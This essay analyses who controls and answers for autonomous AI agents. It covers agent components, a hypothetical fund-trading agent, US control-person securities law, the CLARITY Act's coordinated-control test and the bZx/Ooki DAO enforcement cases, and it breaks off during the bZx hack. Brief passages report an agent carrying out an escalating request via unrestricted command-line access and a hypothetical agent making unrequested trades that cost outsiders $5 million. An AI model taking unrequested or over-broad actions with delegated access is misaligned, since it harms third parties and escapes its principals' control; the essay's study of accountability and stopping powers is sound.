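# Who Counts as Controlling an Autonomous AI Agent, and Who Should Answer for It

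## The parties behind a running agent and what each can do

An autonomous AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Businesses use agents to write software, issue refunds and trade. Somebody sets the goal, and the agent works towards it for hours or sometimes months. When one of its actions harms an outsider, several people and companies could usually have prevented it, each by different means. Courts and regulators then have to decide which of them was in control, and whether that party should also pay for the harm.

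Human control over an agent can be quite loose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Its instructions were to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, a later version lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, say that in this division of control the human keeps "goal autonomy" and the agent gets "solution autonomy". They worry that solution autonomy weakens the link between control and responsibility that regulators rely on.

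### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

The agent picked the steps, but nobody can sue it, because a defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company that can own things and owe duties. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology business, published a legal statement on harm from AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement's starting point is that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable.

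A member of the statement's expert group, Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, draws out a consequence that is easy to miss. Vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong, does not carry over to software. The rule needs a wrongdoer, and an agent is nobody. So a victim cannot prove that the agent behaved badly and send the bill to its boss. The victim usually has to show what some human or company did or failed to do. (The missing "person" causes a separate difficulty in US securities law, where one form of liability depends on controlling somebody else.)

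According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a California statute stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others in the chain share the fault. Singapore's framework for agents also keeps humans accountable. Under the framework, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, organisations should clarify how they divide risks and obligations with outside parties such as model developers.

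*Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses an agent that carried out a request it was given, and considers three parties that might be responsible, each of which failed to use a different power. The owner set no access controls, the developers' framework gave the agent unrestricted use of a computer's command line, and the model provider's training left it open to that kind of escalation.

### What an agent consists of, and who supplies it

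The core of an agent is the model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email or move money on its own. Other software, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness, has to read the model's output and act on it. In the design that *Agentao* (2026) describes, each action the model proposes goes through permission checks before the harness executes it. The harness also connects the model to what *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) treats as an agent's basic components: tools (programs the agent can call to edit files, query a database or make a payment), instructions that set its role and limits, and a memory of earlier work.

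*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places responsibility in the scaffolding because the scaffolding acts, accepting the model's recommendation and activating the tools. The scaffolding also represents its designer's intent. This placement seems right when the designer also runs the agent, but less convincing when someone else supplies the goal, the money and the passwords.

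An agent often depends on things somebody else controls. It needs credentials for the accounts it works in, a wallet if it handles digital money, and a computer to run on, which usually belongs to a cloud company. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) traces who controls what in a typical case. The cloud company has the machines, the model provider has the model, outside firms run the tools, and the application's owner supplies the code and the sensitive data. In one example, a finance business's compliance assistant runs on the business's own control logic and somebody else's model, and relies on a second agent that consults an outside fraud-scoring service.

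The mix of parties varies a good deal between products. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all ran on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI makes both the model and the software of its ChatGPT Agent and hosts the virtual computer on which it works, so one company controls most of the parts. By contrast, a business customer builds a HubSpot Breeze agent by filling in templates on HubSpot's platform, which runs on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product" of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls or sees what the other put in.

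Three names cover most of these roles. The model provider trains the model and either serves it to customers or publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. The agent developer builds the software around the model. The deployer uses the agent for its own purposes and gives the agent access to accounts, data or money. Not everyone uses these terms the same way. Reed and colleagues call the agent developer a "deployer", and the EU's AI Act has its own definitions.

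### Keys, tokens and votes

Agents that handle digital assets can bring in two more groups, key holders and token holders. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many independent computers keep in matching copies, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. The owner of an account spends from it by signing with a private key, which is a long secret number. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not who made it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) therefore describes the key as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has it controls the money. A bank can sometimes reverse a mistaken transfer, but a blockchain has no central office that can reverse a transaction once it is final.

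A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it. A wallet can be a smart contract and enforce rules, such as a cap on daily spending. A contract's author can also give the holder of an administrator key the power to change, pause or drain the contract. A single stolen key could be ruinous, so projects often split this power among several people and require, say, any two out of three to sign.

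Other projects put such decisions to a vote among holders of governance tokens, which are tradable digital tokens that carry votes on the rules of a protocol or an agent. A group that runs a blockchain project this way is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, and it often has no registered legal entity. At MakerDAO, for instance, holders of the MKR token could vote to change settings in the smart contracts that keep the digital currency Dai close to one US dollar. Voting power that looks dispersed may become concentrated. In February 2022, one user gathered enough tokens in Build Finance DAO to pass, on the second attempt, a proposal that let the user issue new tokens. The user then created more than a billion tokens and sold off the group's holdings.

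### A trading agent that loses other people's money

Suppose a company manages an investment fund and deploys an agent to trade the fund's money. The company rents the model from a provider and pays by use. A small firm supplies the software. It wrote the standing instructions, built the trading tools and sends out updates, which the company installs when it likes. The company sets the goal, rents a server from a cloud business, and gives the agent a key that lets it sign trades from the fund's wallet without anyone's approval.

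The wallet is a smart contract that lets two groups restrain the agent. Three people hold pause keys, and any two can freeze the wallet by signing together, but they cannot trade or withdraw money. Holders of a governance token vote on how much the agent may spend in a day, and a vote takes three days. The company keeps a share of the trading gains, and the fund's investors get the rest. The small firm collects a licence fee. Token holders receive no payout, but their tokens may rise in price if the agent does well.

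A month before the losses, the token holders voted to raise the agent's daily limit from $1 million to $6 million. Most holders did not vote. Over six hours one Sunday, the agent made trades that nobody had asked for, and outsiders who had no contract with any of these parties lost $5 million. Under the old limit, the agent could not have placed most of those trades. A pause after the first hour would have prevented most of the loss, but nobody paused the agent. There was no break-in, and nobody meant any harm.

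*The Agent Economy* (2026) imagines a trading agent that crashes a market and asks who its principal is, meaning the person it acts for. With this many people involved with one wallet, the answer depends on which power over the agent one means.

### Seven things that people call control

At the design stage, the provider trained the model, and the small firm chose the agent's tools and decided which trades would go through without a check. Much of that power ends at release, and even before then they can foresee the risks only in part. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting.

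A provider that rents out a model can update it, withdraw it or cut off a customer at any time, because the provider's computers produce every answer the agent receives. A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this power, since anyone with a copy can keep running the model.

Instructing an agent may be one of the weaker forms of control, because an instruction sets the goal but leaves the means open. Granting access gives more exact control, since an agent with no signing key cannot spend. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties the agent to a human who answers for it, from delegation, which is a permission that lasts for a set time and that the owner can revoke early. A provider would struggle to manage these permissions from outside because, as *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) observes, it cannot determine who inside a given business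 may legitimately grant an exception.

The power to stop an agent is the most widely spread, and its effect depends on who uses it. The company can switch the agent off. The provider can cut off the model, and the cloud business can shut down the server. The key holders can freeze the wallet, which leaves the agent running with nothing to spend. None of these undoes a trade already on the ledger. Some real products offer less control. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, while four others ran autonomously with no documented way to do either. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or retract the whole deployment.

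Voting on the rules is slower and cannot change an individual trade, but it determines how much damage the agent can do on a bad day. Taking the profit, unlike the other items on the list, has no effect on what the agent does. It is included because whoever collects the profit has a reason to keep the agent running, and because people who argue about responsibility often point to who profits.

Two parties can have equally real powers and differ in whether they used them. The token holders used theirs to vote for the higher limit, which partly led to the loss. The key holders had the power to pause and did not use it. Each key holder can truthfully say, "I could not have paused it by myself," but any two of them could have, and the third could not have blocked them. Power is also shared ambiguously in a token vote, where a holder with 0.01% of the votes has very little influence and one with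 51% can decide the outcome alone.

When a party exercises control also matters. British law shields the person in the seat of a self-driving car from criminal liability for how the car drives itself, and holds the manufacturer or software developer responsible instead. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes that liability for agents follow control in a similar way, but leaves open how to tell when a user is "in charge" of one. A trading agent has no obvious equivalent of steering or braking. The brief also warns against freeing users from all liability once an agent is highly autonomous, because somebody still chose to deploy it. In the example, the company used its power most heavily before the first trade, when it handed over the signing key.

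| Power | Who holds it | When it works | Alone or shared | What happened before or during the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Model provider (model); small firm (software) | Mostly before release | Each alone, over its own part | Both built their parts for general sale |
| Update or withdraw the model | Model provider | While the agent runs | Alone | The provider changed nothing |
| Instruct | Company (goal); small firm (standing instructions) | Before and during the run | Shared | The company set the goal and left it |
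| Grant access | Company | Before and during the run | Alone | The company handed over the signing key |
| Stop | Company, provider and cloud business; key holders | While the agent runs | Each business alone; any two of three key holders | Nobody stopped it |
| Vote on rules | Token holders | While the agent runs, with three days' delay | Shared, by majority | A minority of holders voted and raised the limit |
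| Take the profit | Company and fund investors; fees to the provider, small firm and cloud business | While the agent runs | Shared | The company kept its share of earlier gains |

The table leaves out what each party knew, which doesn't match what each could do. According to Reed and colleagues, the model's maker usually knows its failure modes but not how customers will use it, while the business at the other end of the chain knows the use but may never hear of the failure modes. They cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability only makes sense where one party has both the knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. The trading agent may have no such party. The provider might have seen the model behave rashly in tests without knowing that it was trading a fund. The company knew how much money was at stake but perhaps nothing about the tests. The three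 key holders, who needed only two signatures to stop the trading, may not have been looking at the wallet on a Sunday.

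## Securities law: control persons and the proposed coordinated-control test

US securities law makes anyone who controls a violator, known as a control person, liable alongside the violator. Congress adopted the rule in the 1930s because it worried that the people behind a fraud would act through dummies. The rule seems to suit a party that could have stopped an AI agent and didn't, but it applies only if the controlled party is also a person. A bill that stalled in the Senate in September 2026 contains a different test, which concerns control over software, and parts of it may be easier to apply to agents.

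### Liability for someone else's violation

The rule appears in two statutes. Section 15 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers people who control a seller of securities, when the seller is liable for false statements in the sale documents or for failing to register the sale. Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is broader. It covers people who control anyone liable under that Act or its rules, including Rule 10b-5, the main ban on securities fraud. Under both sections liability is joint and several, so a victim can collect the whole loss from the control person. (Since 1995, many defendants in private Exchange Act suits owe only their own share unless they knowingly broke the law.)

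A plaintiff must prove that the controlled person breached securities law (the primary violation) and that the defendant controlled that person. Without a primary violation, the claim fails, however much power the defendant had. If the plaintiff proves both, the defendant can raise a defence, which differs between the two Acts. Under section 20(a), the defendant must show that it acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Under section 15, the defendant need only show that it did not know the facts behind the violation and had no reasonable ground to believe they existed.

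Neither Act defines control, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces both, does in its Rules 405 and 12b-2. The rules define it as the power to "direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a person, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. They set no ownership threshold, so a shareholder with 15% who picks the board may have control, while one with 30% who is always outvoted may not.

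In *Hollinger v. Titan Capital* (1990), a salesman for Titan, a brokerage firm, stole money from clients, and Titan argued that he was an independent contractor. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Titan was a control person anyway, partly because the salesman needed a broker to reach the securities markets and Titan could deny him that access. The company that deployed the trading agent had a similar power, since it could have taken back the signing key. Titan could still defend itself by proving that it had maintained a reasonable system of supervision.

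In *Hollinger*, the Ninth Circuit also held that investors do not have to prove that the control person took any part in the wrong. Most other circuits that have decided the point agree, but the Third Circuit and the Second, which includes New York and hears a large share of securities cases, require "culpable participation". The Supreme Court has never settled the dispute. The difference matters most for an owner who did nothing. Such an owner has to prove good faith in the Ninth Circuit, while in the Second the investors must first show the owner's fault, and many trial judges there want facts that suggest at least recklessness.

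Courts also disagree about whether unused power counts as control. The Eighth Circuit, in *Metge v. Baehler* (1985), required the defendant to have actually exercised control over the violator's general operations, though not over the particular transaction. In the Ninth Circuit, having the power can be enough. If a wallet counted as a person, key holders who had never used their pause keys would probably avoid liability under the Eighth Circuit's rule but might not under the Ninth's.

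### Who makes a false statement

The Supreme Court has defined direct liability for fraud much more narrowly. Rule 10b-5 forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement of a material fact, and *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) depended on the meaning of that verb. Janus Capital Management, an investment adviser, ran the Janus mutual funds and helped prepare their prospectuses. The prospectuses suggested that the funds discouraged market timing, a kind of rapid trading that profits at other investors' expense. The adviser had allegedly made secret arrangements to let some customers do it, and shareholders in its parent company sued.

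The Court held, five to four, that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. The fund was a separate legal entity with its own board, so the fund had made the statements, and the adviser was more like a speechwriter. The majority added that Congress had already addressed influence over other people in section 20(a), and declined to read the word "make" as covering such influence more broadly. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that if managers write a false prospectus and fool both the board and the public, perhaps nobody has "made" the false statement, since the managers lack the authority and the board lacks the intent.

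*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) closed part of that gap. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed two investors that a company had $10 million in "confirmed assets", though he knew it had reported less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the content, so under *Janus* Lorenzo was not the maker of the statements. The Court still held him liable because other parts of Rule 10b-5 forbid fraudulent schemes and practices, and knowingly passing on a lie can violate them.

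Suppose an agent posts false news about a company's earnings. The deployer is probably the maker under *Janus*, because it decided that the agent could publish, although it may never have seen the words. The model provider looks more like a speechwriter, whom *Janus* does not treat as the maker. An employee who noticed that the post was false and forwarded it to clients would fall under *Lorenzo*. If nobody noticed, investors would get little help from either case. Rule 10b-5 requires an intent to deceive, which courts usually stretch to cover recklessness, and software has no intent that a court could recognise. The investors' claim would then depend largely on how reckless the deployer was to let the agent publish unread.

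### Coordinated control in the CLARITY Act

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, would divide oversight of digital assets between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC has its own control-person provision and has used it against the founders of a trading protocol. Control matters because a token sale can count as a sale of securities when buyers expect to profit from the efforts of others. Croke Fairchild's *Coordinated Control* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the proposed coordinated-control test to a 2018 speech by William Hinman, then an SEC official. Hinman suggested that once a network is decentralised enough, buyers no longer rely on the efforts of an identifiable person or group.

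The bill would put a list of criteria in place of that intuition. Under the Senate Banking Committee's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, the text of May 2026, the SEC would have to write rules on when a blockchain system is under "coordinated control". The merged Senate text of July, published as the Office of Senator Lummis' *Clarity Act*, keeps the test almost unchanged. The SEC would have to consider how far each of these is true:

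- The system's source code is not open to the public.
- A person or group can shut users out on its own authority, or has special privileges written into the code.
- A person or group under common control has more than 49% of the tokens or of the voting power.
- The system has not yet reached "an autonomous state", and someone can still change how it works without anyone else's agreement.
- The mechanisms that should give the token its value are not working yet.

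No single factor is decisive, and the bill assigns no weights to them. Croke Fairchild expects open code to be necessary but not sufficient, so a project with open code could still fail the test if its founders held 60% of the tokens. The bill also does not define "autonomous state".

Even the test's one number, 49%, is less exact than it looks. Because ownership and votes count separately, a group with 30% of the tokens and 55% of the votes would exceed the threshold. Croke Fairchild says the text leaves unclear how to count a founding team that holds 40% of governance tokens but has delegated most of those votes to outsiders. It is also unclear whether the total includes tokens that insiders cannot yet sell. Low turnout is a more basic problem, because if holders of only a fifth of the tokens vote, anyone with a little over 10% of the supply can win. The user who took over Build Finance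 DAO needed only enough votes to win on the day, which may be far fewer than half of those in existence.

The House passed its own version in July 2025, with a test for a "mature blockchain system", one that is not controlled by any person or group under common control. It set a much stricter limit of 20% on both insiders' holdings and the votes that one person or group could direct. According to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a legislative tracker's summary, certifying a system as mature would move its assets from SEC to CFTC jurisdiction. Certification has less effect in the Senate version, where it mainly affects when insiders can sell.

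#### Votes and emergency powers

Both chambers gave token votes special treatment. A "decentralized governance system" is a transparent, rules-based way for people to agree on how to run a blockchain system. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) text required that participation not be under the "effective control" of one person or group. The Senate committee dropped the word "effective", which might make it easier for a project to qualify when one holder dominates in practice but not formally.

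Under the Senate text, such a governance system is not "a person or a group of persons acting under common control". Its participants count as separate people unless they are under common control or have agreed to act in concert. So if 5,000 holders vote for a change, the SEC could not add their votes together and treat them as one controller. Croke Fairchild describes the system as "a separate legal person", which is hard to reconcile with the wording quoted above. Another clause, though, treats the system and its participants as "separate persons". The firm still seems right that, in practice, a foundation does not avoid being treated as a controller merely by passing its influence through a nominally decentralised DAO. The SEC could still look at who controls the participants.

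A security council that can pause a system in an emergency would not by itself count as common control either, provided that no single person can use the power, the rules are public in advance, and the council acts only against a specific cybersecurity incident or an imminent threat of one. Croke Fairchild thinks the pause committees of the lending protocols Compound and Aave would meet these conditions.

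#### Certification

A project's originator, or someone connected with it, certifies to the SEC in writing that the system is not under coordinated control. The SEC may require outside verification. The certification takes effect after 90 days unless the SEC denies it, or earlier if the SEC says it has no objection. To deny it, the SEC has to act within the 90 days, give ten days' notice, hold a hearing and vote. It can deny a certification later only if circumstances have materially changed.

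In return, insiders can sell sooner. Before certification, they must hold newly acquired tokens for at least 12 months. Afterwards, the minimum is six months, and the cap on how much they can sell in a year is looser. If an insider breaks these limits, token holders can sue to recover the profit. Ending coordinated control is also one of the conditions a project must meet before it can stop making regular disclosures to the SEC.

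None of this determines who pays when a system harms an outsider. A separate part of the bill comes closer to doing so. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), the SEC would write rules on how people who control "non-decentralized" trading protocols must comply with the requirements for securities intermediaries. Galaxy's *CLARITY’s Combined Text Is Here. Now It Needs Votes* notes that the July text extended this part to people who act in concert through an "arrangement, or understanding" as well as a formal agreement. The bill also protects software developers who do not hold customers' funds.

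### What critics object to, and where the bill stands

The National Sheriffs' Association objects to the bill's use of control in its *NSA Letter to Senate on CLARITY Act* (2026). The sheriffs point out that some platforms keep the ability to screen users, report suspicious activity and freeze transactions on request, while others give it up by design. The bill would exempt the second group from anti-money-laundering rules "even though they know bad actors will use them". The Blockchain Association (2026), an industry group, replied that the sheriffs assume everyone who earns revenue in connection with a digital-asset transaction should carry these duties, a premise it says is found nowhere in federal law. That may well be right about existing law, but the sheriffs also objected to what the new law would encourage.

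Democrats had wider objections. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that opponents thought the rules too lenient and disliked giving most oversight to the CFTC, a far smaller regulator. Some also feared that companies would sell what amounts to stock in the form of tokens. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a leading sponsor, answers that the bill already covers anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security" (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). Banks also criticised the July text (Roland, 2026, *Latest US Senate crypto market structure bill decried by Democrats, banks*).

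The industry worries more about delay and uncertainty. Croke Fairchild estimates that the SEC would need at least 18 to 24 months to write the coordinated-control rules. The firm considers the missing definition of "common control" the most consequential ambiguity, because the SEC could borrow a definition from any of several existing laws. One presumes control above 25% of the votes, and another attributes family members' holdings to each other.

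On 15 September 2026 a Senate motion to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed. The bill remained pending after the vote, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). It was still pending in early December, but it expires with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, when the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, take over. Daodu considers passage before the deadline unlikely and reports that House Democrats are discussing a broader bill of their own. Patrick Witt, a former White House crypto adviser, puts the chance of reviving even parts of the bill below 50%, according to Basis Desk's *Patrick Witt* (2026), an AI-generated news report.

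Meanwhile, the SEC proposed its own rules in August. Regulation Crypto Assets would let some projects raise up to $5 million over four years, or larger sums under a second exemption, without registering, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) reports that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, still wants a statute to "future proof" the market. The coordinated-control test is a detailed proposal, but for now it has no legal force.

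### Replacing "person" with "system"

Suppose the trading agent's Sunday trades manipulated the price of a security. The agent cannot be the primary violator, because the Exchange Act defines a "person" as a human being, a company or a government body. The Securities Act adds unincorporated organisations, which might include a DAO but not a program. Section 20(b) of the Exchange Act forbids breaking the law through another "person", so it doesn't cover breaking the law through the agent.

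Section 20(a) can still apply to whoever controls the company. Because the company supplied the signing key, a court might treat the trades as the company's own. If the company was also reckless enough to have broken the law, investors could use the section to sue its chief executive or its parent. They could not use it against the model provider, which has no power over the company's management and policies.

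To reach the provider, a legislature would have to make control over the agent itself the test. The Senate text already contains most of the wording for such a test. It defines a "distributed ledger control person" as someone with "unilateral authority" to control or materially alter how a system works, whether by contract, through a relationship or otherwise. If the references to ledgers were removed, the definition could apply to an agent, and it would classify the parties in the example quite differently from section 20(a).

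| Party | Section 20(a) today | Control over the agent as a system |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Not a control person of the company | Covered, because it can change the model alone |
| Small software firm | Not a control person of the company | Doubtful, because the company decides when to install updates |
| Company | Possible primary violator; its managers may be control persons | Covered |
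| Cloud business | Not a control person of the company | Doubtful, because it can shut the agent down but not change how it works |
| Pause-key holders | Control a wallet, which is not a person | Doubtful, because no one of them can act alone |
| Token holders | Relevant only if their DAO is a person and broke the law | Not covered, unless one holder or a coordinated group controls the vote |

The result for the provider is uncomfortable, because the definition would make a company that rents out a model a controller of thousands of agents whose purposes it may not know. The token holders present the opposite problem, because under the Senate's approach to governance, their vote for the higher limit would not count as anyone's act.

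The bill's protection for emergency powers covers only cybersecurity incidents, and nobody had broken into the trading agent. If the same wording applied to agents, it would not protect key holders who froze the wallet to stop a run of bad trades. They might then hesitate to pause the agent when a pause would do the most good. A version for agents would have to cover at least harmful behaviour by the agent itself.

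The primary violation is much harder to replace. A legislature could ask whether the agent did something that would have been unlawful for a person, but fraud and manipulation depend on intent, so a court would have to decide what the agent intended. Alternatively, the legislature could require only that the agent caused harm. That would extend control persons' liability beyond other people's wrongs to include accidents, unless they could prove a defence.

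The good-faith defence carries over better, especially as the court framed it in *Hollinger*. A deployer would have to show that it had set sensible limits on the agent's access, monitored what the agent did and kept a working way to stop it, rather than that it had supervised a salesman. Section 15's defence would be a poor choice because the model's maker and its customer tend to know different facts, so each could truthfully plead ignorance and the victim might recover from neither.

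Section 20(a) and the CLARITY Act also create different incentives. Under section 20(a), a party with control is exposed to liability, but a good system of supervision is a defense. Under the CLARITY Act, a project gains by showing that nobody is in control. That makes some sense for a token, where the danger to investors is an insider with hidden power, but it fits an AI agent badly. The bill seems to treat a system as "autonomous" if nobody can change it at will, whereas an agent can choose its own trades while its developer rewrites it every week. An agent with public code, widely scattered votes and no pause key would do well on most of the Senate's criteria, even though nobody could stop it at short notice.

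## Ooki, bZx and Lido: administrator keys and token votes

bZx was the trading protocol whose founders the CFTC pursued as control persons. Its history is useful for thinking about agents because the software stayed much the same while the people in charge of it changed. Two founders ran bZx through a company until August 2021, then handed it to whoever held its governance tokens. Less than three months later a thief took about $55 million from its users, and in September 2022 the CFTC went after both the founders and the DAO. The officials and judges who dealt with bZx, and with a later suit against a DAO called Lido, disagreed about which token holders should answer for what a DAO does.

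### How bZx became a DAO

bZx was a set of smart contracts for betting on digital currencies with borrowed money. Suppose a trader expected ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to rise against the dollar-linked currency Dai. The trader put up some ether as collateral. The smart contract borrowed Dai from a pool that other users had filled, exchanged it for more ether, and locked that up until the trader closed the bet. If ether rose, the trader could make several times what the same money would have earned without borrowing. If it fell, the contract kept enough of the collateral to cover the loss.

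bZeroX LLC, owned by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, built bZx. Because it was a limited-liability company, its owners did not normally owe its debts. According to the CFTC's September 2022 settlement order, *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*, only Bean and Kistner controlled the company's administrator keys, which let them change the contracts' code, suspend trading, block withdrawals and direct the money held inside.

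The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) describes two uses of this power in February 2020, after anonymous users allegedly manipulated prices at the protocol's expense. Both times, bZeroX paused trading and withdrawals and then patched the code. The company could not identify the users because it did not check its customers' identities, a policy its website advertised as an attraction.

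On 23 August 2021 bZeroX transferred control of the protocol, including the keys, to the bZx DAO. Kistner had told users on a public call that if regulators asked for compliance, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". From then on, any BZRX token holder could propose a change. Holders discussed it on a forum, often took a non-binding poll, and then held a binding vote in which each person's votes were proportional to their share of the tokens. People the DAO had authorised carried out the result.

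Bean and Kistner stayed involved. The day after the transfer, they proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs, which the holders approved in September. In December the holders voted to rename the group Ooki DAO. The protocol kept offering the same trades and collecting the same kinds of fees.

### The settlement with the founders

The CFTC's charges were about registration rather than fraud. US law requires ordinary customers to do this kind of leveraged trading on a registered exchange. A business that takes the orders and collateral must register as a futures commission merchant, a type of broker, and verify its customers' identities. bZeroX had done none of this. The company and its founders agreed to pay $250,000, jointly and severally, without admitting or denying the findings. Bean and Kistner also had to stop taking part in Ooki DAO and could no longer vote their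 tokens.

For the period before the transfer, the CFTC relied on section 13(b) of the Commodity Exchange Act. It resembles section 20(a) of the Exchange Act, except that the CFTC has to show that the controller either did not act in good faith or knowingly induced the violation. That burden was probably easy to meet in this case, because Bean and Kistner owned the company, approved its decisions and controlled its keys.

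After August 2021 no company controlled the protocol, so the CFTC based its case on membership instead. It argued that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people who join together voluntarily for a common purpose without a corporate charter. It reasoned that any token holder who voted to affect the outcome of a proposal had chosen to help govern the protocol and was therefore a member.

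Courts in several states have held that members of an unincorporated association that operates for profit are personally liable for its debts, as business partners are. The CFTC said Ooki DAO operated for profit because it charged fees, earned revenue and had distributed some of that revenue to members. Bean and Kistner had become members by voting, so under this theory they were liable for whatever the DAO did. The CFTC did not have to show that either founder still controlled the protocol or had voted on anything to do with the illegal trading.

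Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, agreed with the first half of the settlement and dissented from the second. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, pointed out that Congress had given the CFTC three ways to hold one person responsible for another's violation. The CFTC could show that the other person acted on the defendant's behalf, that the defendant controlled them, or that the defendant knowingly helped, but membership is not one of the three grounds. To support liability based on membership, the CFTC had cited two contract disputes and a case in which the plaintiff won $7,500 for a leg broken in a fall. All three were private disputes under state law, and Mersinger doubted that they could justify penalties that only a government can impose.

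Mersinger also gave an example in which two people hold the same tokens and only one of them takes part in a single vote, on a matter unrelated to trading rules. Under the rule, the one who votes becomes liable for every violation by the DAO, and the other does not. This would be true even if the first holder had voted to make the DAO obey the law.

Mersinger would have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting, which requires knowing about the wrongdoing and intentionally helping with it. They had set up the DAO to run a protocol they knew well, and they kept promoting it. That charge seems to fit the founders better, and it would have reached the same result without threatening every voter. It is less useful when nobody knew that anything was wrong. For example, the people who voted to raise the trading agent's daily limit had no idea that it would make bad trades, so the charge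 would not apply to them.

### The case against Ooki DAO

On the day of the settlement, the CFTC also sued Ooki DAO itself in a federal court in San Francisco. The DAO had no address or officers, so the agency delivered the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted them on its forum. Discussion of how to respond soon began on the forum, but nobody came to court to defend the DAO.

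Four outside groups did take part, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. They argued, among other things, that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), writing that "someone must be responsible" for the protocol's alleged violations of federal law. He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used its keys, so it could sue the DAO that now decided how to use them.

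Orrick took a wider view of membership than the CFTC had. On the facts alleged, holders who never voted seemed to "still comprise the DAO", because the point of having a token was to be able to vote, and anyone who did not want that power could sell or give away the token. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023) stresses that the ruling was preliminary. It settled that the DAO could be sued and had received proper notice, but the DAO could still argue later that the Commodity Exchange Act did not apply to it.

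The DAO never made that argument, and on 8 June 2023 it lost by default. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, the statutory maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the DAO to stop the violations and take down its website. According to Gray's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO, With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* (2023), the court also permanently banned the DAO from trading and registration, and its order to remove the site extended to outside web hosts and domain-name services.

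The order did not require anyone to shut down the smart contracts. Token holders could have voted to pause them, but no token holder was before the court. Orrick thought closing the website might be the only way to give the injunction any effect. A court faced with an agent run by a DAO might have the same difficulty, and would probably give orders to the cloud or model provider because they are easier to find.

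A default judgment binds a defendant that did not appear, so Ooki DAO owes the penalty and must obey the injunction. The judgment is much weaker as evidence of what happened, because the judge assumes that the plaintiff's properly pleaded allegations are true. Orrick declined to adopt the "Findings of Fact" that the CFTC had drafted. In their settlement, the founders neither admitted nor denied running the platform unlawfully, although Orrick's order says they had admitted it.

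Orrick held that a DAO like the one the CFTC described is an association, and therefore a "person" that can break the Commodity Exchange Act. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it, so Gray's description of the decision as "precedent-setting" is too strong. The CFTC had sued only the DAO, and Orrick did not decide whether the agency could collect the penalty from individual holders.

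### The theft and the negligence claim in Sarcuni

A separate group sued the people behind the DAO for money. On 5 November 2021 a hacker emailed one of bZx's developers a Word document containing malicious software. When the developer opened it, the hacker got into the developer's wallet and found private keys. The keys gave full access to the protocol on two of its three blockchains, Polygon and Binance Smart Chain, and the hacker took about $55 million. The funds on Ethereum, the third blockchain, were safe because bZx had finished installing better protection there.

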